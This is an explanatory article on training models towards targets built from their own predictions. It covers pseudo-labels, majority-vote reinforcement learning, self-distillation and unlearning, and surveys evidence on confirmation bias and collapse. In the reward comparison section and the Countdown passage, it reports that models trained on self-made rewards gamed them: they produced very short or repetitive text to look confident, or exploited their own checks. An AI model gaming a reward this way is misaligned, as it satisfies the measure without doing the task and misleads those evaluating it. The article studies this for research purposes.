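# Risks of training a model on targets built from its own predictions

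## What it means to train a model on its own predictions

Self-training means training a model towards self-targets, which are targets computed from the model's own predictions. In ordinary supervised training, each example instead has a gold label, a correct answer known from outside the model, and training moves the model's prediction towards that label. Engineers use self-training to improve a model on questions to which nobody has the answers, to make it behave without a long prompt the way it behaves with one, or to make it forget part of its training data.

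Training a model on targets made from its own predictions can change the model, even though such targets seem to contain no information the model lacks. The effect depends on how the procedure turns the prediction into a target, and a few lines of algebra can show what it is.

### Predictions, targets and the gradient

The algebra is the same for an image classifier that chooses among classes and for a language model that chooses the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model first produces one number for each possible answer, called a logit, zᵢ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

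pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raising one logit raises that answer's probability and lowers all the others. For example, a model might assign probabilities p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.08, 0.02) to a question's four possible answers, A, B, C and D.

Training compares p with a target distribution q, usually by the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ. If the gold label is A, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the cross-entropy is −log 0.6, about 0.51. It would fall to zero if the model were certain of A. A target may also spread over several answers, and for that case *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) splits the cross-entropy into two terms, H(q) + KL(q ‖ p). H(q) is the entropy of the target, a measure of how spread out it is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), measures how far the prediction is from the target, and it is zero only when the two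 agree. Since H(q) does not depend on the model, any change to the model that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The KL divergence is not symmetric, so KL(p ‖ q) is a different quantity, and some methods use it.

To see which way training moves the logits, substitute the softmax into the loss. Since log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), the cross-entropy equals log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σₖ qₖzₖ, and its derivative with respect to zᵢ is

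pᵢ − qᵢ

or prediction minus target. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so an answer's logit rises if its probability lies below the target and falls if it lies above. What the procedure really adjusts is the model's parameters, and the logits follow from those. Every question shares the same parameters, so a push on one question also shifts the predictions on others.

### Ways to make the target

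A self-target has the form q = F(p). The procedure holds q constant during the gradient step, an operation known as stop-gradient. Without it, the loss for a target that copies p would be the model's own entropy, H(p), and minimising that would drive all the probability onto one answer. With q held constant, the rule p − q applies whatever F is. For the four-answer question, the common choices of F give the following results.

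| Choice of F | Formula for q | Target | Gradient p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | qᵢ = pᵢ | (0.6, 0.3, 0.08, 0.02) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Harden | 1 for the most probable answer, 0 elsewhere | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.08, 0.02) |
| Sharpen, temperature T = 0.5 | pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T) | (0.79, 0.20, 0.01, 0.001) | (−0.19, 0.10, 0.07, 0.02) |
| Majority vote | 1 for the most frequent answer in m samples, 0 elsewhere | (1, 0, 0, 0) if A wins | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.08, 0.02) |
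| Condition on extra context f | the model's probabilities given f | (0.2, 0.7, 0.08, 0.02), assumed | (0.4, −0.4, 0, 0) |
| Delete A and renormalize | 0 for A, pᵢ / (1 − 0.6) for the rest | (0, 0.75, 0.2, 0.05) | (0.6, −0.45, −0.12, −0.03) |

If the target is an exact copy of the model's predicted distribution, training on it doesn't change the model. Hardening replaces that distribution with a pseudo-label, a single answer chosen by the model and treated as correct during training. Sharpening is milder, and it approaches hardening as the temperature goes to zero. Both move probability towards answers the model already prefers, and neither uses the correct label. For example, if the model gives answer A a probability of 0.6, hardening sets A's target to 1, which is 0.4 above the prediction, even if the correct answer is B.

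Song and Zheng point out that, for a language model, sharpening the distribution over whole texts differs from lowering the temperature at each token. Suppose the first token is "a" with probability 0.6 or "b" with probability 0.4, and that "a" has ten equally likely continuations while "b" has only one. Sharpening the first token alone at temperature 0.5 raises the probability of "a" to 0.69. Sharpening whole texts at the same temperature lowers it to 0.18, because the single text that starts with "b" has probability 0.4, while each text that starts with "a" has probability 0.06.

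Majority voting uses the final answer, which a model may reach through many different chains of reasoning. The model doesn't give the probability of a final answer directly, so the procedure estimates the most likely answer by sampling. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), drew 64 responses per question, took the most frequent final answer as the label, and trained on 32 of the responses with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward instead of minimizing cross-entropy, but here it pushes the model in the same direction as cross-entropy training on the majority answer. If only A earns the reward, the expected reward is the probability of A, and increasing it moves the logits by 0.6 × (0.4, −0.3, −0.08, −0.02), which is the hardening step scaled down. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in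 *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show that for any reward of 0 or 1, reinforcement learning on a single question pushes the model in the same direction as a target made of its own distribution restricted to the rewarded responses.

The average target gets sharper as the number of votes grows. With one vote, the majority-vote label is a random sample. With three votes, and ties broken at random, A wins about 69 per cent of the time and B about 25 per cent, so the average target is somewhat sharper than p. With many votes, A nearly always wins. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two possible errors. The sampled majority may differ from the model's most probable answer, or that answer may itself be wrong. For questions with two possible answers, they bound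 the chance of the first error by exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where m is the number of votes and ρ is the model's probability of answering correctly. This bound shrinks quickly as m grows. More votes do not correct the second error, so if the gold label on the four-answer question is B, 6,400 votes return A more reliably than 64 do.

### Self-distillation: the same model with and without context

Copying, hardening, sharpening and voting all use only p. Self-distillation trains a model, the student, to match the output probabilities of a copy of itself, the teacher. It usually adds outside information, because the teacher reads some extra context f along with the question x, while the student reads only x.

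The context can be a worked demonstration, as in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), or feedback on a failed attempt, as in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, the model is asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes one that includes n, and the feedback is an instruction to leave n out. The teacher rescores the old answer token by token instead of writing a new one, and its probabilities drop where the code went wrong. The context sometimes adds a lot. On a test of choosing the right software tool call, the base model used by Shenfeld and colleagues solved 42 per cent of examples unaided and all of them with a matching demonstration in its prompt.

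A language model predicts one token at a time, so the procedure also has to settle whose text the two roles score. Write h for the text so far. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, set out the two standard versions. In off-policy self-distillation the teacher generates the text, and the loss at each token is

KL( teacher given x, f, h ‖ student given x, h )

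In on-policy self-distillation the student generates the text, and the order is reversed:

KL( student given x, h ‖ teacher given x, f, h )

Both apply a stop-gradient to the teacher. Without it, training could reduce the loss by moving the teacher towards the student, and the model could learn to ignore f.

The off-policy loss puts the target first in the KL divergence, so its gradient on the logits is exactly p − q. With the student first, the gradient on logit i at a given point in the text becomes pᵢ(log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − KL(p ‖ q)). For the context row of the table, that gives roughly (0.42, −0.38, −0.03, −0.01), compared with (0.4, −0.4, 0, 0) for the target-first order. Here the two losses push the logits in nearly the same direction, and both gradients are zero when student and teacher agree. The losses differ when the teacher gives almost no probability to a token the student still produces,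 because the student-first loss then becomes very large.

The argument for on-policy text is that the student gets guidance at its own mistakes, which the teacher's text might never contain. Shenfeld and colleagues contrast this with earlier context distillation, in which the student learned from text a teacher had generated under a fixed prompt. The order of student and target in the KL divergence is a separate choice from the source of the text. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with the student first, then found that putting the target first worked better on the student's own text.

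### Deleting an answer

Deletion sets the model's probabilities for chosen answers to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to one. The result, called a renormalized self-target, is used in unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, apply renormalization to image classifiers that have to forget a class. An older approach gives each image of that class some wrong label. On the four-answer question, the target might then be (0, 0, 1, 0), which discards everything the model had learned about how B, C and D compare. Renormalizing keeps their probabilities in the same proportions, 15 to 4 to 1. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) interprets the renormalized target as the model's prediction conditional on the answer being one of those that remain. The KL divergence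 has to take this target as its first argument. Seo, Kim and Han (2024), in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, print it with the model's output first. Read literally, that divergence would be infinite whenever the model gives the deleted answer any probability.

### Why exact samples give no push on average

The commonest form of self-training uses none of these functions openly. The model generates answers, and the procedure trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy. That looks like hardening, because each target is a single answer, but on average it is a copy. For a sample y from the model's own distribution p, the expected gradient of the log-probability is

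E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y) / p(y) = Σ ∇p(y)

= ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

In the four-answer case, the label is A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent, and so on. The average label is therefore p, and the average of p − q is zero. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) use this argument in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* to show that sharpening is not inherent in self-training and must come from the ways a real loop departs from the ideal one.

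Real loops draw finite samples, which adds noise. The push from a single draw on A's logit averages zero but has a standard deviation of 0.49, larger than the steady 0.4 that hardening applies. Huang and colleagues show that when a model trains on a fresh batch of its own samples at every step, its parameters form a martingale, a random walk whose expected next position is the current one. Such a walk can still narrow the model's output. Suppose a model splits evenly between two answers, and chance is equally likely to move the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 or to 0.4 and 0.6. The average prediction stays the same, but entropy falls in both cases. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls at every step where entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the possible updates, but nothing guarantees this concavity throughout a large network.

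Repeated passes over the same samples break the argument for a different reason. Suppose the model samples B, and one large training step (of size 1, applied directly to the logits) raises B's probability from 0.3 to 0.59. If the loop then trains on B again, B is no longer a fresh sample from the current model. Fresh samples would push the model in random directions that average out, but reusing the old sample pushes it towards B a second time.

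Truncated sampling also changes the target. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a set total probability, often 0.95, and drops the rest. On the four-answer question, this removes D and gives an average target of (0.612, 0.306, 0.082, 0), a small, unintended case of delete and renormalize. Where one token already has a probability of 0.95 or more, truncation leaves only that token, and the loop becomes hardening. Repetition and truncation together accounted for the sharpening that Sumit and colleagues measured in their loop.

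### Frozen and moving targets, one round and many

It matters a great deal which version of the model produces a self-target. A frozen target is computed once from the starting model and stays the same throughout training, while a moving target is recomputed from the current model as training goes on.

Sharpening at temperature 0.5 with a frozen target moves the model to (0.79, 0.20, 0.01, 0.001), where it stops. If the procedure instead recomputes the target from each new model, the next targets are roughly (0.94, 0.06, 0.0003, 0) and (0.996, 0.004, 0, 0), and they continue towards certainty in A. Mild sharpening, applied often enough, therefore leads to the same result as hardening. Recomputing the target also matters when the target is an unmodified copy of the model's prediction. If noise moves the model to (0.5, 0.4, 0.08, 0.02), a frozen copy of the original prediction gives the gradient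 (−0.1, 0.1, 0, 0), which pulls the model back. A copy recomputed from the new model gives a gradient of zero, so the error remains.

Many procedures keep the target frozen within a round and update it between rounds. Sumit and colleagues had a model answer 3,000 questions, trained it on those answers, and had the resulting model answer the same questions again, for five rounds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues update the target more often, using each updated student as the teacher for the next step, which they call recursive self-distillation. A result from one round with a frozen target is weak evidence about what happens over repeated updates.

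How quickly to update the teacher is partly an empirical question. Hübotter and colleagues compared several teachers on a set of competitive programming problems by the best accuracy their students reached. With a teacher that always used the student's latest weights, the student reached 36.1 per cent, and training eventually diverged. Students reached 48.8 per cent with a teacher frozen at the start, 49.3 with a slow running average of the student's weights, and 50.6 with a blend of the current and initial teachers. The two slowly changing teachers thus did slightly better than the frozen one, but other comparisons favour freezing the teacher. Song and Zheng describe one method for which a frozen teacher beat a continuously updated one on a puzzle game and on medical questions.

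Papers also disagree about whether to recompute an edited target as the model changes. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) reports that the output tended to collapse to the most frequent token when the target kept changing with the model, so its method computes the target from the initial model only. Zhou and colleagues also freeze their target. Seo and colleagues recompute the renormalized target throughout and call the procedure highly stable, but they alternate it with ordinary training on images the classifier should still recognise. Because a recomputed target retains any distortion that earlier steps left among the remaining answers, some of the stability may come from that ordinary training.

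Researchers draw different conclusions about training on self-targets. Some think it locks in the model's existing errors, because it rewards the model for agreeing with itself and includes no check on whether its answers are right. Others think self-targets are neutral on average and often useful, because they can extend what the model gets right with more samples or more context to the conditions in which it usually works. A third view, which concerns only edited targets, is that deleting an answer from the model's own prediction and training on the rest can erase the knowledge behind that answer.

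## The view that self-made targets lock in existing errors

The view that self-made targets lock in a model's errors is older than language models. Engineers first used these targets to train classifiers with fewer labels, and found that a classifier could become very confident in its own mistakes.

### From self-training to confirmation bias

Gold labels are expensive because people have to supply them, while unlabelled photographs and text cost almost nothing. Semi-supervised learning therefore trains a model on a few examples with gold labels and many without. *Semi-Supervised Learning via Compact Latent Space Clustering* (2018) traces the oldest method to a 1965 paper by Scudder. The method trains a classifier on the labelled examples and, from time to time, uses it to classify the unlabelled ones. It then adds the confident classifications to the training set as if they were correct.

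Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-Supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, expressed a similar idea by adding the entropy of the model's predictions on unlabelled examples, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, to the loss. Lowering this entropy makes those predictions more confident. For the earlier four-answer question, where p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.08, 0.02), the gradient of this term on the logits is about (−0.26, 0.08, 0.13, 0.06), so a descent step raises the logit of the most probable answer and lowers the other three.

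The cluster assumption gave a reason to expect that more confidence would help. Under this assumption, examples of one class form a dense group, with sparse gaps between the groups. If that holds, a classifier that is confident about nearly every example must have its boundaries in the gaps, and unlabelled examples are informative because they show where the gaps are. Grandvalet and Bengio reported that the weight on the unlabelled data gave some protection where the assumption failed. But a large network can also satisfy the entropy term without finding the gaps. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes a network that lowered the entropy by bending its boundary around individual data points.

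In 2013 Dong-Hyun Lee introduced Pseudo-Label, which made the approach popular for deep networks. The method turns the network's confident predictions on unlabelled examples into hard labels and trains on them. *Deep Dive into Semi-Supervised ELBO for Improving Classification Performance* (2021) calls this implicit entropy minimization. *Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) explains this by showing that the loss on a pseudo-label is −log of the largest probability, which is a kind of entropy (the Rényi entropy of infinite order).

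Later methods such as FixMatch (2020) use a pseudo-label only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, for example 0.95. This removes doubtful labels but not confident errors. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, ran FixMatch on bird photographs, 15 per cent of them labelled. As they raised the number of species from 10 to 200, the pseudo-labels became less accurate and test accuracy dropped rapidly.

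Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) call this problem "confirmation bias" in *Mean teachers are better role models*. They consider a network that acts as both teacher and student. It predicts the class of an image under one sample of random noise and learns to match that prediction under another. If the loss puts too much weight on agreement, the penalty for disagreeing with the teacher outweighs the penalty for misclassifying a labelled image, and the student stops learning anything new.

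Tarvainen and Valpola reduced this hazard by using a running average of the student's weights as the teacher. On photographs of house numbers with only 250 labels, a network trained on the labels alone had an error rate of 27.8 per cent. Plain self-teaching, though more exposed to confirmation bias, lowered the rate to 9.7 per cent, and the averaged teacher lowered it to 4.4 per cent.

### How a classifier becomes surer of its mistakes

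Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the effect directly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes respectively. A 13-layer network first trained on the labelled images for ten epochs (passes through the data). It then trained on all the images, and after each epoch its predictions became the next epoch's targets for the unlabelled ones. These targets were probability distributions over the classes, so on their own they would have changed the network little, but the loss also included an entropy term that sharpened them.

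The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixup, discourages extreme confidence by training the network on blends of two images. For example, a blend of 30 per cent cat and 70 per cent dog gets the target 0.3 cat and 0.7 dog. The second guaranteed at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100. The validation errors, in per cent, were as follows.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
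|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.4 | 11.4 | 48.5 |
| 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 | 46.6 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 | 41.8 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 | 38.8 |

Arazo and colleagues also tracked the network's confidence in its wrong predictions. With plain pseudo-labels, this confidence rose sharply during training, and both remedies reduced it.

To see why scarce labels make things worse, split the loss into two parts:

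loss = N_l × (average loss on labelled images) + N_u × (average loss on unlabelled images)

Here N_l and N_u are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled images. With 4,000 labels among 45,000 training images, the unlabelled part has about 10 times the weight of the labelled part. With 500 labels, it has 89 times the weight, and a batch of 100 contains about one labelled image. The network also starts out less accurate with 500 labels, so more of its early pseudo-labels are wrong.

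Pseudo-label accuracy can drop abruptly as the number of labeled examples falls. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, trained a small network on two interlocking crescents of points. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but clearly worse with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training iterations, the network corrected few of its wrong pseudo-labels. Adding better pseudo-labels for a few epochs helped most at the very start of training, which fits the idea that early errors persist.

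These experiments partly support the view. With 500 labels, plain pseudo-labels may have done harm. The test error was 52.4 per cent with them and 43.6 per cent for a network that Arazo and colleagues trained on the labels alone, though that network also had extra regularization. In the same comparison with 4,000 labels, plain pseudo-labels gave a lower error than labels alone, 11.4 per cent against 19.3. Mixup also provides some evidence against the view, because it adds no gold labels and still cut the error with 500 labels from 52.4 to 32.1 per cent. How firmly errors lock in depends partly on how hard the network fits its targets.

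### The information argument

Self-training of language models often uses no gold labels at all, and then a more general argument applies. A self-target is a function of the model's parameters, perhaps with some random sampling. Write T for the true answer, θ for the parameters and q for the self-target. Since q depends on the truth only through θ, the data-processing inequality from information theory gives

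I(T; q) ≤ I(T; θ)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

The same point holds for a single observation. Suppose someone knows that a model answers A 60 per cent of the time, and then sees it answer A again. The model would have given A with probability 0.6 whether the truth was A or B, so the observation is no evidence about which is true. A procedure that raises the probability of A in response counts old evidence twice.

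*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) extends the argument to repeated training. Without fresh human data, feedback from an environment or a fixed outside check, each new model gets information about the truth only through the previous model. That information cannot systematically grow, and sampling and approximation errors usually reduce it. Research on the collapse of generative models has studied this loss over many generations of models. The paper gives the example of a model that was trained to judge responses and had to infer the grading criteria from each conversation. Its criteria drifted, so its judgements got worse even though the responses stayed the same.

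Some developers of self-training methods accept this limit. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) introduces a method that improved small models on problems they had generated themselves. The paper acknowledges that the method can only amplify existing knowledge, and that consistent errors still enter training because the method checks answers for self-consistency instead of correctness.

To show that self-targets lock in errors, the argument also needs an account of what training does to right and wrong answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) notes the apparent conflict between self-improvement and the data-processing inequality, and describes the leading explanation, which is that models contain "hidden knowledge" that is difficult to access. For example, if the correct answer is A, a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 is wrong 40 per cent of the time when it samples one answer.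 Hardening makes it right every time without adding information. The inequality therefore limits how much the parameters can reveal about the truth, but a model's everyday answers may be well below that limit.

### Convergence to the first majority answer

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give such an account for language models in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They study rewards computed from the model's own outputs, mainly rewards based on the majority-vote label.

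The derivation starts from a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which favours high reward and penalizes distance from a reference model:

expected reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

A larger β means a stronger penalty. For a fixed reward r(y) on each response y, the distribution that maximizes this objective has a closed form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model's distribution and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With a majority-vote label, r is 1 for every response that ends in the majority answer and 0 for every other response. The update therefore multiplies the first group by e^(1/β) and then rescales everything. If the majority answer starts with a total probability of p, it ends with

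p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose the majority answer has a share of 0.4 and 1/β = 1. Each update then multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, so the first update raises its share to (0.4 × 2.718) / (0.4 × 2.718 + 0.6) = 0.64. If each updated model becomes the reference for the next update, the share rises to 0.83 and then 0.93. Over the same three updates, a correct answer that began with a share of 0.3 falls to 0.18, 0.08 and 0.03.

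Each gradient step in real training covers only part of this distance, but He and colleagues prove that training still reaches the same endpoint, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every step makes progress. The proof in their appendix takes progress to mean covering at least some fixed minimum fraction of the distance to the optimum. The majority share then converges to 1, and with full updates the remaining probability eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update. The final model keeps the starting model's relative probabilities among responses that reach the first majority answer and gives all other responses zero probability.

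To check the assumptions, the researchers trained on four maths problems, one at a time, and drew 1,024 responses at each of 50 steps. The most common answer to each problem never changed. On one problem, its share rose from 6.6 per cent to 18.5 per cent by step 10, 79.9 per cent by step 20 and 99.0 per cent by step 50. The larger experiments drew only 8 responses per problem, though, and with so few samples the most common answer can easily change from one step to the next.

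The result also depends on updating the reference during training. If the reference stayed at the starting model in the example above, the best share would be 0.64 however long training went on. When He and colleagues added a KL penalty to their majority-vote runs, it delayed the loss of accuracy by only about 40 steps. But they set β to 0.005, and at that value the formula multiplies the majority's odds by e^200. The penalty was therefore very weak, and their test does not show that a strong one would fail.

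The theorem is also limited because it treats each question separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Defenders of self-training reply that wrong labels on different questions may push those parameters in different directions, so that their effects partly cancel.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 maths problems with majority-vote labels. A comparison run used gold labels. At first the two runs scored about equally on three sets of competition problems, with the majority-vote run sometimes ahead. Later the majority-vote model agreed more and more with its own majority answers while its accuracy fell.

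The researchers then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the KL penalty and the number of votes. Nearly every setting eventually led to collapse, meaning a loss of accuracy. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Runs with more votes collapsed sooner. Those with 32 votes collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while those with 8 or fewer lasted the whole epoch.

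They also compared five rewards, and the failures differed.

| Reward | A response scores well if | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | its final answer is the most common one | slow decline |
| Self-certainty | the model's next-token distributions are far from uniform | slow decline |
| Probability | the product of its token probabilities is high | very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | the average entropy of the next-token distributions is low | repetitive text |
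| Trajectory-level entropy | the average log-probability of its tokens is high | repetitive text |

The responses are short because multiplying token probabilities favors shorter text. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, while a hundred have a product of 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but rewards a model for padding its response with predictable text. In three of the five failures, therefore, the model not only locked in wrong answers but also found a way to look confident without solving the problem.

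He and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but its timing varied a lot with the starting model. Under deliberately harsh settings, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to reach the point where fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards matched those that gold labels would have given. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on gold labels. In another comparison, a Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions kept its reward accuracy above 80 per cent for the whole run, while the base model fell to nearly zero by step 200. A longer run might have ended differently. All of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Within both families tested for the effect of size, the smaller model lasted longer, so these comparisons give no reason to expect larger models to be more stable.

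### Single problems and small datasets

To see whether training corrects errors or amplifies the model's existing preferences, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 maths problems for 100 epochs, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident, without changing whether this answer was correct. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sampled response with the highest reward was usually correct.

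This fits the theory well, but a follow-up experiment is harder to explain. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, trained the model on each one alone, and tested it on two problems it had not trained on. Both went from wrong to right, so training on errors had improved other answers. However, these same two problems had also gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so they were already known to benefit from sharpening.

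Dataset size also made a large difference. He and colleagues ran 600 steps of majority-vote training on between 32 and 16,384 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems kept their accuracy, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, and the pattern held. They also trained on 32 problems picked so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model converged on those wrong answers but still improved on two sets of competition problems.

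Their explanation is that a model can memorize answers to a few problems through small, local changes, while a large set forces the model to change its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was only half as large for the model trained on 32 problems as for the one trained on 512.

These results don't fit the simplest reading of the theorem. With 32 problems per step, 600 steps cover each problem 600 times in the smallest set but only about once in the largest. The theorem describes repeated reinforcement of one majority answer, which should be strongest in the smallest set. Agreement there did rise quickly to nearly 100 per cent, but general accuracy survived. In the largest set, the model had almost no chance to reinforce its answer to any particular problem, so the damage must have spread from one problem to the next through the shared parameters,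 a process the theorem leaves out.

He and colleagues report another result that the theorem cannot explain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote labels on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. If training only reinforced the starting model's majority answers, accuracy could not exceed the 50.8 per cent that model reached by majority vote over 1,024 answers. The trained model reached 68.1 per cent with single answers. The difference is about five problems, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on several problems.

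### Errors that more votes cannot fix

The remaining part of the case builds on the distinction that Wang and colleagues draw between sampling error and a most probable answer, or population majority, that is itself wrong. For questions with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that the sampled majority differs from it. The chance of a wrong label is then exactly

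U = B + (1 − 2B)V

If the model's majority answer to a question is right, the chance that voting produces a wrong label shrinks exponentially with the number of votes. If the majority answer is wrong, the chance of a correct label shrinks in the same way, so extra votes make a wrong label more likely. For example, if a model answers correctly 60 per cent of the time, the chance of a wrong label is at most 28 per cent with 64 votes and at most 0.6 per cent with 256. If it answers correctly only 40 per cent of the time, the chance of a wrong label is at least 72 per cent with 64 votes and at least 99.4 per cent with 256.

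Across many questions, the error rate of the labels therefore approaches the fraction of questions on which the population majority is wrong. Wang and colleagues give an upper bound on the error of a model trained on such labels, and the bound includes this fraction however many questions or votes the procedure uses. Because it is only an upper bound, the trained model could still be more accurate than its labels. A more serious problem is that the model's own outputs generally do not reveal which questions the majority gets wrong, since 90 per cent of the votes can agree on an answer whether it is right or wrong.

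They illustrate this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all the majority-vote labels were wrong throughout. The share of responses that agreed with the majority rose towards 100 per cent, while the model's accuracy eventually fell from 0.8 per cent to zero. Because the model had so little accuracy to lose, the run is better evidence that agreement can grow without correctness than that self-training destroys ability.

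Other runs in the same study started from higher accuracy. Majority-vote training lowered the same model's accuracy from 39.5 to 10.9 per cent on a set of 1,351 university-level maths questions, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started at 43.5 per cent on those questions, collapsed before the end of training. But across the five models and six benchmarks that Wang and colleagues tested, training with plain majority voting raised final accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. Training with a reward for low entropy collapsed in 11.

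The solution proposed by He and colleagues is a reward that does not depend on the model's confidence, such as the result of running a program or checking a formal proof. They also tested a weaker substitute, in which the model checks its own work on a task where checking is much easier than solving. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and then judged, in a separate step, whether it used the right numbers and equalled the target. Around step 200 these judgements became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them, but they recovered, and the share of puzzles it actually solved kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent on puzzles outside the training set.

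## The view that self-made targets are neutral or useful

Defenders of self-targets can accept that such targets contain no new information about the truth, but they argue that a model can have other faults. It may have fitted the noise in its labels, or it may rarely produce the answer it gives the highest probability, and its own predictions can be enough to correct either fault. Training on an exact copy of the predictions has no effect on average, so on this view any harm or benefit comes from what a procedure adds to the copy.

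### Retraining as regularization

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced knowledge distillation to deep learning. This method trains a student network on the output probabilities of a teacher network, usually a larger one. These probabilities contain more information than a label. For example, a photograph of a cat might get a probability of 0.1 for "dog" and almost 0 for "lorry". In 2018 Furlanello and colleagues described born-again networks, in which the student has the same architecture as the teacher. The student was often more accurate than its teacher on new data, although it had received no new information about the task.

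*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) gave the first mathematical account of this gain. The paper studies regression, where the targets are numbers. The procedure picks the function with the smallest penalty among those that fit the training targets to within a mean squared error of ε. The penalty might measure how sharply the function bends. The next round repeats this with the chosen function's predictions as the targets.

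The proof writes the targets as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. Each pattern has a positive number d, which is large for smooth patterns that incur little penalty and small for jagged ones. A single fit multiplies the weight of each pattern by

d / (c + d)

where c is a positive number that depends on ε. Every weight shrinks, and the weights of jagged patterns shrink most.

For example, suppose the truth is one unit of a smooth pattern with d = 1, and label noise adds half a unit of a jagged pattern with d = 0.1. If c = 0.1, each fit multiplies the smooth weight by 0.91 and the jagged weight by 0.5.

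| Stage | Smooth weight | Jagged weight | Squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First fit, to the labels | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.071 |
| Self-distillation, round 1 | 0.83 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Round 2 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| Round 3 | 0.68 | 0.031 | 0.101 |

The first round of self-distillation removes more noise than signal. Little noise remains by the second round, so that round removes mostly signal and the model underfits.

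The example keeps c constant, but in the proof c rises with every round, because smaller targets need more shrinkage to reach the same error ε. Eventually the targets are so small that a function equal to zero everywhere fits them to within ε, and the solution collapses to zero and stays there. If ε were zero, the first fit would reproduce the labels, and every later round would reproduce the first fit.

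Allowing a larger error in a single fit does not have the same effect. However large c is, one fit can shrink the jagged pattern at most 10 times as much as the smooth one, because their values of d differ by a factor of 10. The four fits in the table shrink it 10.9 times as much, and more rounds would increase this ratio.

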